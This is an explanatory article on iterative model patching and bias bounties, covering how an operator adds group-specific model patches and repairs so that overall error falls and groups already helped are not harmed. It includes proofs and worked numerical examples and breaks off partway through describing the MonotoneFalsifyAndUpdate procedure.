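# Iterative model patching: revising a model for one group without raising overall error or the error of groups already identified

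## The problem: improving one group without harming another

Iterative model patching is a method of revising a prediction model already in use. Someone finds a group that the model handles badly and offers another model that does better on it. The operator then uses the better model for that group and the old one for everyone else, and can repeat this for each new group found. If the operator does this carefully, every revision lowers the overall error, and no group that an earlier revision helped gets worse by more than a small stated tolerance.

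Attempts to improve a model for one group often harm another, largely because of how developers train models, so it is unusual to be able to guarantee that this won't happen.

### Models, groups and losses

A prediction model uses the recorded facts about a case, called its features, to guess a fact that is not yet known, called its label. Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, uses the example of a model that predicts whether a patient will have an adverse outcome. To train such a model, developers fix a model class, the set of models the training method may choose from, such as all straight-line boundaries or all decision trees of a certain depth. The training method then looks for the model in the class with the lowest error on past cases.

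The loss of a model f, written L(f), is its average error over the whole population. If a wrong prediction costs 1 and a right one costs 0, the loss is simply the error rate. A group is any set of cases that a yes-or-no function g of the features picks out, and L(f, g) is the average error of f over the members of g. Groups may overlap in any way: a woman of seventy at a rural clinic belongs to at least three. The group weight μ(g) is the share of the population that belongs to g. Overall loss is then a weighted average:

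L(f) = μ(g) × L(f, g) + (1 − μ(g)) × L(f, everyone outside g).

Because overall error weights each group by its size, a model can have a low overall error rate and still do badly on a small group. If it is wrong half the time on a group that makes up 2% of the population, those errors add one percentage point to the overall error rate.

Developers have to estimate all these quantities from labelled cases. Estimates from the training cases are too optimistic because training fits the model to those cases. Developers therefore set aside some labelled cases, called a holdout set, and use them only for checking.

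Face recognition shows how wide the gaps between groups can be. British police have been able to search the Police National Database by face since 2014. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Home Office tests after a 2021 update to the search algorithm found seven times as many correct matches, but also more false positives for women than for men and uneven performance across racial groups. More recent tests by the National Physical Laboratory, reported by the technology news site DIGIT, put the false positive rate at 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The size of the gap depends on how operators configure the search, and a UK Parliament committee wrote in a letter that the hundredfold difference between Asian and white faces occurs under "certain settings". Beyond Britain, Singal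 (2026) reported in September, in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, that gaps between demographic groups persist in the latest face recognition results from the US standards institute NIST, even as the top-ranked algorithms change.

The group need not be demographic or identified in advance. Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, give the example of lung cancer images. Some aggressive cancers are rarer than other kinds, so a training method that optimizes only overall accuracy may produce a model whose errors fall mostly on the aggressive ones.

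### A trade-off inside a fixed class

Retraining the model with more attention to the neglected group can fail, as a small example shows. Suppose group A is 60% of people and group B is the other 40%. The model class contains only rules based on one feature, which is "high" for half of each group and "low" for the other half. In A, 90% of people with a high value have a positive outcome, compared with 10% of people with a low value. In B, these rates are reversed.

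| Rule | Error on A | Error on B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive if high | 10% | 90% | 42% |
| Positive if low | 90% | 10% | 58% |
| Always positive, or always negative | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Positive if high, but the opposite rule for B | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Ordinary training picks the rule "positive if high" because its overall error, 42%, is the lowest in the class. The rule is wrong on about nine in ten members of B. Any other rule on that feature that lowers B's error raises A's, even if the rule is randomized. Let d be the probability of a positive prediction on a high reading minus the probability of one on a low reading. The error is then 0.5 − 0.4d on A and 0.5 + 0.4d on B. These add up to 100%, so any reduction in B's error raises A's by the same amount. More data would not help, because no rule in the class avoids this tradeoff.

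The last row of the table avoids the tradeoff by using a rule outside the original class. "If the person is in B, use the opposite rule" depends on group membership as well as the high/low feature. It lowers B's error from 90% to 10% and leaves A's error unchanged.

Richer classes have the same problem. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, describe two groups, S and T, and a class of hyperplanes (flat boundaries that divide the cases in two). Each group has a hyperplane that makes very few errors on it but does badly on the other group. If S is small, T's hyperplane satisfies the usual training objective.

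In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight bias-mitigation methods on 44 prediction tasks that used tables of data on income, credit, reoffending and similar subjects. Thirty-two of the tasks had a single sensitive attribute, which gave 256 pairs of a method and a task. The true positive rate (the share of deserving people who get a favourable prediction) rose significantly for the disadvantaged group in 142 of these pairs and fell significantly for the advantaged group in 130. When the researchers applied the best available method only to members of the disadvantaged group, those members still gained, the advantaged group kept its results, and overall accuracy stayed comparable. This matches the pattern in the last row of the table, but the gains are not quite the same as lower error, because the eight methods also raised the disadvantaged group's false positives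 in 156 of the 256 pairs.

Language models show a looser version of this pattern, in studies that do not directly measure group error. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four debiasing techniques to ten models, targeting one kind of bias at a time (gender, race, religion or profession) and measuring all four. Reducing the targeted bias frequently made others worse. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar result after training language models against gender bias. Aggregate scores improved, but results on physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability got worse in ambiguous contexts.

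Chand and colleagues measured models' preference for stereotyped sentences. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and only 78 test items were about religion.

### Why the conflict disappears outside the class

A Bayes-optimal model makes, for every input, the prediction with the lowest expected loss given the available features. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, point out that a model f is Bayes-optimal if and only if there is no group g on which another model h has lower loss, L(h, g) < L(f, g).

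To prove this, first suppose f is Bayes-optimal. Then no other prediction has a lower expected loss on any input. The loss on a group is an average over its inputs, so no other model can have a lower loss on any group. Now suppose f is not Bayes-optimal. Then its predictions are worse than the best ones on some set of inputs that covers a positive share of the population. Let g be that set and let h be a Bayes-optimal model. Then h has a lower loss than f on g.

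One model exists that is best overall and on every group, however the groups overlap. Globus-Harris and colleagues attribute the familiar trade-offs to optimising over a fixed class of models, and they avoid them by letting the class grow as people discover new groups.

Which model is Bayes-optimal depends on the features available. In the example, the rule with 10% error everywhere is Bayes-optimal if the features include membership of B. The remaining 10% is noise that no model can remove. But if the records hold only the high/low reading, then "positive if high" is Bayes-optimal, with 42% overall error, and no patch can reduce B's 90% error. B would not count as a group in the sense defined above, since no function of the features picks it out.

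Bayes optimality is usually impractical to reach, and in general no feasible amount of data and computing can expose every departure from it. Researchers therefore pursue a weaker goal, multi-group learning. They fix a collection of groups and a reference class of models, and seek one predictor f that does nearly as well on every group as the best reference model for that group. In the version Globus-Harris and colleagues use, f may fall short of that model on a group g by at most ε/μ(g), where ε is a small tolerance and μ(g) is the group's share of the population. With ε at 0.01, the allowed shortfall is 2.5 percentage points for a group that makes up 40% of the population. For a group that makes up 1%, it is 100 points, so the bound guarantees nothing.

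When groups are disjoint, as A and B are, one can in principle solve the problem by training a separate model for each and combining them. This fails when groups overlap, because a person in two groups whose best models disagree can receive only one prediction. One could divide the population into cells of people who belong to exactly the same groups and train a model on each cell, but twenty overlapping groups can produce more than a million cells, most of them nearly empty. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026) prove in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* that this approach does poorly when there are many groups, whereas the amount of data that better methods need grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

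### Two other aims: equal error and the worst-off group

Much work on fairness in machine learning aims instead for equal error rates across groups. In the example class, only rules with d = 0 achieve this, and they err on 50% of each group. Switching to such a rule lowers B's error by forty points but raises A's by the same amount, and overall error rises from 42% to 50%.

Equality between groups can come about without benefiting anyone, which Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call "levelling down". For example, a cancer screening model can reach equal detection rates by missing more cancers in the group it used to serve well. Blum and Lykouris (2020), in *Advancing Subgroup Fairness via Sleeping Experts*, object to equality as a goal on similar grounds. They argue that patients and borrowers want accurate predictions, since a patient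 wants the right drug and a borrower is often better off without a loan that will end in default. They grant that measures of balance are useful where the people concerned are not seeking accuracy, as in predicting whether defendants will reoffend.

Another aim, known as minimax fairness, is to make the highest group error as low as possible. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, show that within a given class of models this is never worse for any group than requiring equal error. If some model in the class has the same error e on every group, then the minimax model's highest group error is at most e, so no group's error exceeds e. The errors can still be high. In the example, the minimax rule is again the one with 50% error on both groups, because no rule in the class has a lower maximum error.

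Minimax fairness also ignores how hard a group is to predict. Suppose the outcomes in one group are so noisy that no model gets below 40% error. A model with 35% error on another group can still be minimax-optimal, even if 5% was possible. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) addresses this by minimising the highest group error first, then the second highest, and so on. This removes the avoidable error, but when the model must come from a fixed class, lowering one group's error can still raise another's.

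Patching compares the error on each group with the lowest error achievable for that group, so gaps between groups may remain. If the best possible error is 5% on one group and 30% on another, a model that attains both has fully met the aim, and anyone who objects to the gap itself will need a different method. Patching can also raise a legal problem. A patch for group B has to test for membership in B at prediction time, and Diana and colleagues note that the law can forbid using protected attributes as features in fields such as credit and insurance. Minimax training needs these attributes only during training.

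### Where the idea came from

Blum and Lykouris studied this aim in a setting where people arrive one at a time and the model must predict for each. They called a rule unfair to a group if another available rule does significantly better on that group, and said that the better rule "witnesses" the unfairness. Their method, drawn from research on "sleeping experts", combines rules that each apply to only some cases. It performs nearly as well on every group as the rule proposed for that group, so no group would gain by leaving to set up its own lending agency, for example. They also found that the aim can be impossible for overlapping groups if performance is measured by the average of the false positive and false negative rates.

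Rothblum and Yona extended the idea to the standard setting, in which a developer trains once on a fixed dataset, and called it multi-group agnostic learning. Their algorithm worked for any finite collection of groups, but it relied on reducing the task to a more general and fairly demanding problem.

Two research teams then independently developed the simple list-shaped update at the centre of patching. Tosh and Hsu called theirs Prepend, because it puts each new group test at the front of a list, and they focused on how much data it needs for groups fixed in advance. Globus-Harris and colleagues framed an equivalent procedure as a "bias bounty", after the bug bounties that software companies pay to outsiders who find security holes. In their version, outsiders submit a group together with a model that does better on it, and the operator checks the submission and adds it to the deployed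 model. Nobody has to list the groups beforehand. Twitter had run a week-long bias bounty on its image-cropping algorithm in 2021, but with written entries and human judges. *Shaky Prepend* (2026) is a variant of the list-shaped method that needs less data and copes better with small groups.

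## Proposing and applying a single patch

A patch starts as a proposal, which may come from an outside researcher or an employee of the operator. The proposal consists of a function g that determines whether a case belongs to a group, and a model h that is supposed to predict better than the deployed model f on that group. If h does have lower loss on the group, the pair (g, h) is called a certificate of sub-optimality, because it proves that f was not the best possible model.

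### Why a proposal needs both a group and a better model

Proposers submit a function g rather than a list of the model's mistakes so that the operator can run it on people the proposer has never seen. Anyone can make a list of mistakes for any imperfect model. A model with 30% error gets about 300 people wrong in a test on 1,000, and a proposer could present those 300 as a "group" on which the model always fails. Such a list doesn't show whom the model will misjudge next week. If g has only memorised the 300 cases, it will pick out almost nobody in a new sample, and the supposed problem disappears.

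A proposer who identifies a group must also supply a better model h for it. Globus-Harris and colleagues give the example of blurry images. An image classifier may have a high error rate on them, but if the blur has destroyed the relevant detail, no model can do better. The high error is then no sign that f falls short of Bayes optimality, and there is nothing to patch. Requiring h limits patches to groups where improvement is possible, since h must have lower error than f on the group.

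This rule leaves the work to the proposer. A patients' association might notice that a hospital's model fails its members but have nobody who can train a replacement. Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge this burden and suggest software to reduce it. A proposer could mark some cases the model handles badly and let the software train a g that identifies similar ones, or supply only g and let the software try standard methods for training h.

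A proposal faces few other restrictions. The group function g can be one line of code or a large trained classifier, but it can use only features that the operator has at the moment of prediction. The model h can be very inaccurate outside the group, because the operator will never use it there. The group can also be the whole population, in which case the proposal is to replace the model, as in ordinary machine learning contests.

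*Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) describes how this worked in a student competition to predict incomes from census records. Teams uploaded g and h as saved, runnable models, and a server scored them on data the teams could not see. Scoring them meant running other people's code, so the organisers ran it in an isolated container without internet access and scanned each file for suspicious imports. Many honest submissions failed the security checks because a team had used a different version of a software package.

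### The gain

Globus-Harris and colleagues grade certificates by two numbers. For positive μ and Δ, a pair (g, h) is a (μ, Δ)-certificate of sub-optimality for f if

- the group is large enough: μ(g) ≥ μ, and
- the improvement is large enough: L(f, g) ≥ L(h, g) + Δ.

The product μΔ measures how much the certificate is worth. With the exact group weight and the exact improvement, this product is the gain:

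gain = μ(g) × (L(f, g) − L(h, g)).

When the loss is the error rate, the gain is based on the number of people in g whom h gets right and f gets wrong, minus the number whom f gets right and h gets wrong. The gain is that difference divided by the size of the whole population. People for whom f and h make the same prediction don't affect the difference.

Suppose a population has 1,000 people and the deployed model errs on 30% of every group. The operator has set the tolerance ε at 0.02 and accepts any proposal with at least that gain. Here are four proposals, each measured against the original model:

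| Proposed group | Errors now | Errors with h | Gain | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 people | 120 | 40 | 0.080 | Yes |
| All 1,000 people | 300 | 270 | 0.030 | Yes |
| 200 people | 60 | 45 | 0.015 | No |
| 50 people | 15 | 0 | 0.015 | No |

In the last row, the operator rejects h even though it makes no errors on its group of 50 people. The gain can never exceed μ(g) × L(f, g), because h cannot make fewer than zero errors. If f has 30% error on a group and ε is 0.02, the group needs at least 67 of the 1,000 people to qualify.

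Proposers can partly avoid this problem by combining groups. If four separate groups of 50 each have a perfect model, one proposal can cover all 200 people, with an h that applies the right model to each group. Its gain is 0.06, well over the threshold. But someone has to find all four, and any later protection applies to the 200 people taken together, not to each group of 50.

Weighting by size allows for the fact that a sample contains less evidence about a small group than about a large one. Some such allowance is unavoidable. Globus-Harris and colleagues mention the alternative of allowing the same shortfall on every group but giving guarantees only for groups above a minimum size. Tosh and Hsu's version of the procedure, Prepend, compares the improvement on the group alone with a threshold that may differ between groups. *Shaky Prepend* includes a simulation comparing this rule with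 one that uses the gain, on groups of very unequal size and with only 120 training points per run. Accepting patches by gain produced lower loss, both overall and on the worst-off group. This result agrees with the statistical argument, though it comes from one small artificial test.

There is no formula for choosing the threshold ε. The organisers of the student income competition replayed it with different values. A higher threshold produced a worse final model, and a lower one made the model overfit to chance patterns in the data used for checking. Globus-Harris and colleagues advise trying several values with trusted users before opening a competition.

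### What a large gain proves

The gain is closely tied to the aim of doing nearly as well on every group as the best available model. Fix a collection C of pairs (g, h), such as all the pairs that proposers could submit, in which every group has positive weight. Call f ε-optimal for C if, for every pair in C,

L(f, g) ≤ L(h, g) + ε/μ(g).

Globus-Harris and colleagues prove in two steps that f fails this condition exactly when some pair in C has a gain above ε.

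1. Suppose f is not ε-optimal. Then for some pair in C, L(f, g) − L(h, g) > ε/μ(g). Multiplying both sides by μ(g) gives a gain greater than ε.
2. Suppose some pair in C has a gain greater than ε. Dividing by μ(g) gives L(f, g) − L(h, g) > ε/μ(g), so f is not ε-optimal.

A pair with a gain of exactly ε does not prevent f from being ε-optimal, so an operator who accepts every gain of at least ε is slightly stricter than necessary. When no such pair is left, every remaining gain is below ε and f is ε-optimal.

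The claim that the model is nearly as good as possible on every group covers a huge number of groups, but a single pair with a large gain refutes it. Certificates with tiny gains can be ignored, because if f is far from optimal in this sense, a certificate with a large gain exists. Okoroafor states the aim of multi-group learning in these terms, requiring that no pair have a gain above ε.

C determines how demanding the condition is. Suppose C contains every possible group and every possible model, and let f\* be a Bayes-optimal model. Since f\* is at least as good as any h on every group, the gain of (g, h) is at most μ(g) × (L(f, g) − L(f\*, g)). Since f\* is also at least as good as f outside g, extending the group to the whole population never lowers this bound. The largest possible gain is therefore L(f) − L(f\*), achieved by replacing f with f\* for everyone.

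With no restriction on groups or models, a model is therefore ε-optimal on every group exactly when its overall loss is within ε of the minimum. Such a model can still do badly on a very small group g, because the allowed shortfall ε/μ(g) is so large there. Looking at groups separately matters because nobody can search all possible models. Finding a single h that is better for everyone may be infeasible, while finding one that is better for patients at a particular clinic may be fairly easy.

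### Applying the patch

Once the operator has accepted a certificate, the update is simple. For each new case x, the patched model f′ works as follows:

- if g(x) = 1, predict h(x);
- if g(x) = 0, predict f(x).

Globus-Harris and colleagues call this step ListUpdate, and Prepend uses the same step. Applying the update doesn't require retraining f or h, or knowing how either works.

The effect on the loss follows from the formula for overall loss as a weighted average.

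1. Inside g, f′ makes the same predictions as h. Therefore L(f′, g) = L(h, g).
2. Outside g, f′ makes the same predictions as f. Therefore L(f′, outside g) = L(f, outside g).
3. By the weighted average, L(f′) = μ(g) × L(f′, g) + (1 − μ(g)) × L(f′, outside g).
4. Substituting the first two lines gives L(f′) = μ(g) × L(h, g) + (1 − μ(g)) × L(f, outside g).
5. The old model's loss was L(f) = μ(g) × L(f, g) + (1 − μ(g)) × L(f, outside g).
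6. Subtracting line 4 from line 5 gives L(f) − L(f′) = μ(g) × (L(f, g) − L(h, g)).

The right-hand side of line 6 is the gain. For a (μ, Δ)-certificate it is at least μΔ, so overall loss falls by at least that much. The group gets h's predictions and everyone outside it gets the same predictions as before, so lowering the group's loss also lowers the overall loss.

In the population of 1,000, the proposal consists of a group of 400 people and a model h1 that errs on 10% of them. The current model errs on 30% of them, so the improvement is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. Multiplying by the group weight of 0.4 gives a gain of 0.08. The patch reduces errors inside the group from 120 to 40 and leaves the 180 errors outside it unchanged. Total errors fall from 300 to 220, or from 30% to 22% of the population, which matches the predicted gain.

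The same arithmetic works on real data. Globus-Harris and colleagues list the patches that one student team found in a class exercise with census records. The team's first patch covered men, who made up 52.38% of the data, and lowered their error rate by 11.33 percentage points. Multiplying the two gives 5.93 points, which is how much overall error fell, from 27.96% to 22.03%. The team's last patch covered a group that a classifier had found by learning where the model went wrong. Error in that group fell by 24 points, from 56% to 32%, a much bigger improvement than the men's. But the group made up only 0.09% of the data, so overall error fell only from 16.70% to 16.68%.

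The proof makes no assumptions about what kind of models f and h are or how they were found. It requires the loss to be an average over individual cases, so that a mistake on one person counts the same in every group that includes them. The average of the false positive and false negative rates does not meet this requirement, because a missed positive weighs more in a group with few positives than in a group with many. One mistake can therefore have different weights in two overlapping groups. Blum and Lykouris found that the aim can be impossible under this measure. Rothblum and Yona characterise, under natural conditions, the loss functions for which a predictor close to the best on every group is guaranteed to exist.

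When predictions are numbers, such as estimated incomes, the update has a compact form:

f′(x) = f(x) + g(x) × (h(x) − f(x)).

*Shaky Prepend* multiplies the correction by a step size η between 0 and 1, so a patch moves the prediction only part of the way from f to h. This resembles gradient boosting, a training method that builds a predictor from many small corrections, but each correction applies to only one group. If the loss is convex, as squared error is, a half step reduces the loss by at least half as much as a full step. Choosing between half and full steps did not improve the theoretical guarantee, but in simulations with 200 training points it gave lower loss than always taking full steps, both overall and on the worst group.

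### Why the patches run out

Each accepted patch lowers overall loss by at least ε, and loss cannot go below zero. Write f0 for the original model and fT for the model after T patches. Then

0 ≤ L(fT) ≤ L(f0) − Tε, so T ≤ L(f0)/ε.

In the example, L(f0) is 0.30 and ε is 0.02, so the operator can accept at most 15 patches starting from f0. The patch for the 400 people had a gain of 0.08, so it lowered the loss as much as four minimal patches would. The remaining loss is 0.22, which allows at most 11 more patches.

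The bound is usually loose, because part of the loss is noise that no patch can remove. No model can have lower loss than the Bayes-optimal f\*, so the argument gives the tighter bound T ≤ (L(f0) − L(f\*))/ε. If 10% of outcomes in the example were unpredictable, the limit would be 10 patches instead of 15. An operator normally doesn't know L(f\*) but can compute L(f0)/ε in advance.

Tosh and Hsu prove the same kind of bound for Prepend, which starts from the model with the lowest training loss in a reference class. If that loss is at most α and every accepted patch has a gain of at least ε0 on the training data, Prepend stops after at most α/ε0 rounds.

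The total payout of a bias bounty is also limited, because the gains of all the patches add up to L(f0) − L(fT), which is at most L(f0). An operator who pays $1,000 for each percentage point of gain on a model with 30% error therefore owes at most $30,000, no matter how many people take part or how they divide up their submissions. Without such a limit, a participant might collect money indefinitely by moving the same errors back and forth between groups.

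### What it means when nobody can find another patch

Eventually, no one proposes a patch with a gain of at least ε. How much this proves depends on who searched and how. If a search procedure covers a fixed collection C and always finds a qualifying pair when C contains one, then finding none proves that f is ε-optimal for C, though it proves nothing about groups and models outside C.

A public bounty has no fixed collection. When participants stop finding improvements, either the model is nearly optimal on every group or no participant can show that it isn't. Globus-Harris and colleagues argue that this is, in a strong sense, the best one can hope for, because some departures from Bayes optimality are infeasible to expose. For example, suppose a strong cipher with a secret key determined every label from the features. A model that contained the key would never be wrong, but the labels would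 look like coin flips to anyone without it, so they could not produce the certificate.

Real prediction problems are rarely that difficult, but the conclusion still depends on the participants. A bounty that attracted five people for a weekend supports a much weaker conclusion than one that ran for a year with large prizes. If a group's error stays high despite a serious search, Globus-Harris and colleagues take this as evidence that the problem is in the data, and that the operator should collect more informative features or a more representative sample of the group.

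### Why the model has to grow

After several patches, the model is a list of tests for group membership, ordered from newest to oldest. To predict for a person, the operator goes down the list and uses the model for the first group the person belongs to. If the person belongs to none of the groups, the operator uses the original model.

This list generally lies outside the class of models that its parts came from. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows why it has to with a very small example. Two groups, P and Q, overlap so that a third of the population is in P only, a third in both, and a third in Q only. The outcome is positive for half of those in P only, two thirds of those in both, and nobody in Q only. The class contains just two models, "always positive" and "always negative". The table gives the errors of these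 models and of two lists that combine them.

| Model | Error on P | Error on Q | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 41.7% | 66.7% | 61.1% |
| Always negative | 58.3% | 33.3% | 38.9% |
| Test P first: positive in P, negative elsewhere | 41.7% | 16.7% | 27.8% |
| Test Q first: negative in Q, positive elsewhere | 58.3% | 33.3% | 38.9% |

The best constant prediction is "positive" for P and "negative" for Q, so neither member of the class is best for both groups. Ordinary training would choose "always negative". A single patch that predicts "positive" for P has a gain of 2/3 × (58.3% − 41.7%), or 11.1 percentage points. The patched model matches the best constant on P and beats the best constant on Q, because "positive" is also the better prediction for people who belong to both groups.

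The last row of the table uses the same two models and the same two groups but tests Q first, and it does worse, so the order of the list matters. Tosh and Hsu show that no formula can reliably order the pairs by scoring each one only on the size of its group and the loss of its model on that group. They construct two populations in which all these sizes and losses are identical, yet every possible list, in at least one of the two populations, leaves some group with a loss at least one eighth above the best achievable in the class.

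Patching avoids the difficulty by measuring each proposal against the current model. Suppose the operator had started from "always positive" and patched Q first, which gives the bad list in the last row. The pair (P, "always positive") would then have a gain of 11.1 points. Accepting it would put P at the front of the list and lower overall error to the same 27.8%.

The class of possible models grows quickly with the length of the list. With 20 groups and 100 reference models, there are 100 models with no patches, up to 200,000 lists with one patch and up to 400 million with two. This growth lets patching escape the trade-offs of a fixed class, but it also makes overfitting easier and so requires more data. If the number of groups is finite, a list never needs more patches than there are groups. When two patches cover the same group, the newer one applies to every member of the group before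 the older one is reached, so the operator can delete the older patch without changing any predictions.

### Storage and prediction time

The operator of a list with T patches has to keep T group tests and T + 1 models, which in the example means at most 15 tests and 16 models. Storing them could be inconvenient if each model is a large neural network, but prediction remains fast because the operator runs only one model for each person. People who belong to none of the groups go through every test before they reach the original model, so a slow g slows prediction more than a slow h. The bound on the number of patches limits both the storage and the testing time in advance.

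Other methods with the same aim produce predictors that need much more storage or computation. Deng and Hsu (2024), in *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups*, describe Tosh and Hsu's more data-efficient method, which comes from research on sleeping experts, as a randomised ensemble with one predictor for every training example, and they doubt whether a practical implementation exists. *Shaky Prepend* runs the method in simulations but notes that it takes more storage and time than the lists. Okoroafor's method has the best possible data requirement up to logarithmic factors, but in its deterministic form each prediction takes n² evaluations of stored pairs, where n grows in proportion to 1/ε². At ε = 0.02, 1/ε² is 2,500, which gives a rough figure of more than six million evaluations, ignoring constants and the complexity of the classes. For the same ε, the list needs at most 50 group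 tests and one model evaluation per prediction, even if the original model is always wrong.

### What a plain list leaves unprotected

The proof that loss falls covers only the patched group and the population as a whole, so a patch can raise the error of other groups, including those that earlier patches helped. Suppose that, after the patch for the 400 people, someone proposes a group of 300 people, 100 of whom are among the 400. The current model makes 10 errors on those 100 and 60 on the other 200. The new model h2 makes 30 errors on the 100 and 15 on the 200. The operator accepts the patch because it reduces errors in the group from 70 to 45, a gain of 0.025. Total errors fall from 220 to 195. But because the newest test comes first, the 100 people in both groups now get their predictions from h2, and the error rate among the original 400 rises from 10% to 15%.

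## Repairing earlier groups after a patch

The operator can undo this kind of harm by returning the earlier group to a version of the model that had lower error on it. Globus-Harris and colleagues call this a repair. A repair is itself a patch, since it pairs a group with a model that does better on it. But the model is an earlier version of the deployed one, so nobody has to train or submit a new one.

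### Two groups and one repair

Suppose the second proposal covers 500 people (group 2) instead of 300, and 200 of them are among the 400 people whom the first patch helped (group 1). The original model is f0, the first patch produces f1, and the second produces f2. The new model h2 makes 50 errors on the 200 people in both groups, compared with 20 for h1. On the other 300 members of group 2, it makes 15 errors, compared with 90 for f0.

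| Version | Errors, group 1 only (200 people) | Errors, both groups (200) | Errors, group 2 only (300) | Errors, neither (300) | Total errors | Error on group 1 | Error on group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1, after the first patch | 20 | 20 | 90 | 90 | 220 | 10% | 22% |
| f2, after the second patch | 20 | 50 | 15 | 90 | 175 | 17.5% | 13% |
| f3, after the repair | 20 | 20 | 15 | 90 | 145 | 10% | 7% |

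The operator accepts h2 because it lowers group 2's errors from 110 to 65, a gain of 0.045. Total errors fall from 220 to 175, but group 1's error rate rises from 10% to 17.5%. The repair then gives every member of group 1 the prediction f1 would have made. Group 1's error rate returns to 10%, and total errors fall to 145. The repair gains 0.4 × (0.175 − 0.10) = 0.03, which is above the threshold of 0.02.

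The repair also lowers group 2's error rate, from 13% to 7%. The second patch changed nothing for members of group 1 who are outside group 2, so within group 1, f1 and f2 differ only on the 200 people in both groups. The 30 errors that the repair removes are therefore errors on group 2 too. The same reasoning applies to any two groups, so with only two, one repair is enough to return group 1 to the error rate its own patch achieved, and it leaves group 2 with a lower error rate than its patch did.

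The operator could instead have protected group 1 by testing for it first, so that h1 handled the 200 people in both groups. In this example, that would also have given 145 errors. But if h2 had made only 5 errors on those 200 people, testing for group 1 first would have missed the improvement, because h1 makes 20 errors on them. Putting the new patch first, and repairing only when an older group gets worse, keeps such improvements.

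A stricter operator could refuse any update that harms a group. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, propose such a rule for releasing new model versions. The developer fixes the groups and a tolerance for each in advance. If a test on separate data fails to show that every group stays within its tolerance, the developer keeps the old model for everyone. With a tolerance of five percentage points, this rule would block h2 because group 1 loses 7.5 points, so total errors would stay at 220 and group 2's error rate at 22%. A repair does better here because the patched model is a list, which lets the operator return group 1 to the old version while the other 300 members of group 2 keep h2.

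A patch for one group can raise the error of an earlier group that partly overlaps it, and in general no order of patching rules this out. Deng and Hsu study hierarchical groups, where any two groups are either disjoint or nested. Their method builds a decision tree from the largest groups down and gives a subgroup its own model only if that model does significantly better than the parent group's. A better model for a subgroup also lowers the parent's loss and doesn't affect groups elsewhere in the tree.

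*Shaky Prepend* includes a simulation designed to produce this conflict. Updating one group lowers the predictions on a region it shares with the smallest group, which can raise the smallest group's loss even though total loss falls. Tuning the method for total loss made the update more likely, while tuning it for the worst-off group often prevented it. The method has no repair step, so it protects the smallest group by giving up the improvement elsewhere.

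### Why a repair points to a version of the whole model

In the example, sending group 1 back to f1 is the same as applying h1 again, because f1 uses h1 for every member of group 1. The two fixes can differ once other patches have improved group 1. Suppose a later patch for an overlapping group lowers group 1's errors from 40 to 25, and another patch then raises them to 60. Applying h1 again would bring group 1 back to 40 errors, or 10%, while sending it back to the version just before the harmful patch would bring it to 25, or 6.25%. For this reason, Globus-Harris and colleagues reject the simpler fix of reapplying h1.

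The difference also appeared in one of their experiments, which predicted employment from New York census records. Several repairs for racial groups pointed back to the version of the list created by adding the patch for older people. For Black people, for example, that version was more accurate than the decision tree trained only on Black people's records. A list that combines several models can be more accurate for a group than any single model in it, because different models work best for different members of the group.

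Tosh and Hsu's Prepend has no repair step and does not need one for its aim, which is to bring each group's loss close to that of the group's best single model in a fixed reference class. If a patch pushes a group's loss too far above that level, the group and its best model qualify again as a pair, and Prepend puts the pair back at the front of the list. When Prepend stops, every group's loss is close to that of its best reference model, though it may have been lower earlier in the process. An operator who updates a deployed model over months or years has a reason to want groups to keep those earlier gains, since people notice when a service that had improved for them gets worse.

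### When one repair causes another

With three or more groups, a repair can harm a group that the original patch did not harm. For example, in a different population of 1,000 people, the operator has already patched groups A and B, which have 200 members each and share 100 of them. The current version is the best so far for each group. Someone then proposes a new model for the whole population.

| Version | Errors, A only (100 people) | Errors, both (100) | Errors, B only (100) | Errors, everyone else (700) | Total errors | Error on A | Error on B |
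|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the proposal | 10 | 40 | 10 | 200 | 260 | 25% | 25% |
| New model for everyone | 70 | 10 | 40 | 100 | 220 | 40% | 25% |
| After sending A back | 10 | 40 | 40 | 100 | 190 | 25% | 40% |
| After sending B back | 10 | 40 | 10 | 100 | 160 | 25% | 25% |

The operator accepts the new model because it reduces total errors by 40, but it raises A's error rate from 25% to 40%. B's rate stays the same, because the new model makes 30 fewer errors on people in both groups and 30 more on people in B only. When the operator returns A to the previous model, B loses those 30 improvements and its error rate rises to 40%, so the operator has to repair B as well. After both repairs, A and B have their original error rates, the other 700 people have the new model, and total errors have fallen from 260 to 160.

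Each of the two repairs removes 30 errors, a gain of 0.03. But because a repair moves a whole group, it can undo an improvement on part of that group. The new model made only 10 errors on the 100 people who belong to both groups, and after the repairs that number is back to 40. Anyone can recover this improvement by proposing those 100 people as a group of their own, with the new model as h. That patch also has a gain of 0.03, and it lowers the error rate to 10% on both A and B and the total number of errors to 130.

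Proposals that cover everyone are especially likely to need repairs because they overlap with every earlier group. In the student income competition, Globus-Harris and colleagues found that each of the later whole-population updates to the shared model triggered repairs. The students who submitted these updates meant to replace the whole model, but the result was still a combination of old and new models.

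### MonotoneFalsifyAndUpdate

Globus-Harris and colleagues turn these steps into a procedure called MonotoneFalsifyAndUpdate. "Monotone" refers to the aim that an identified group's error should only go down. The procedure works as follows:

1. Take the next proposal (g, h) and estimate its gain against the current model on the holdout set. If the gain is too small, reject the proposal and take the next one.
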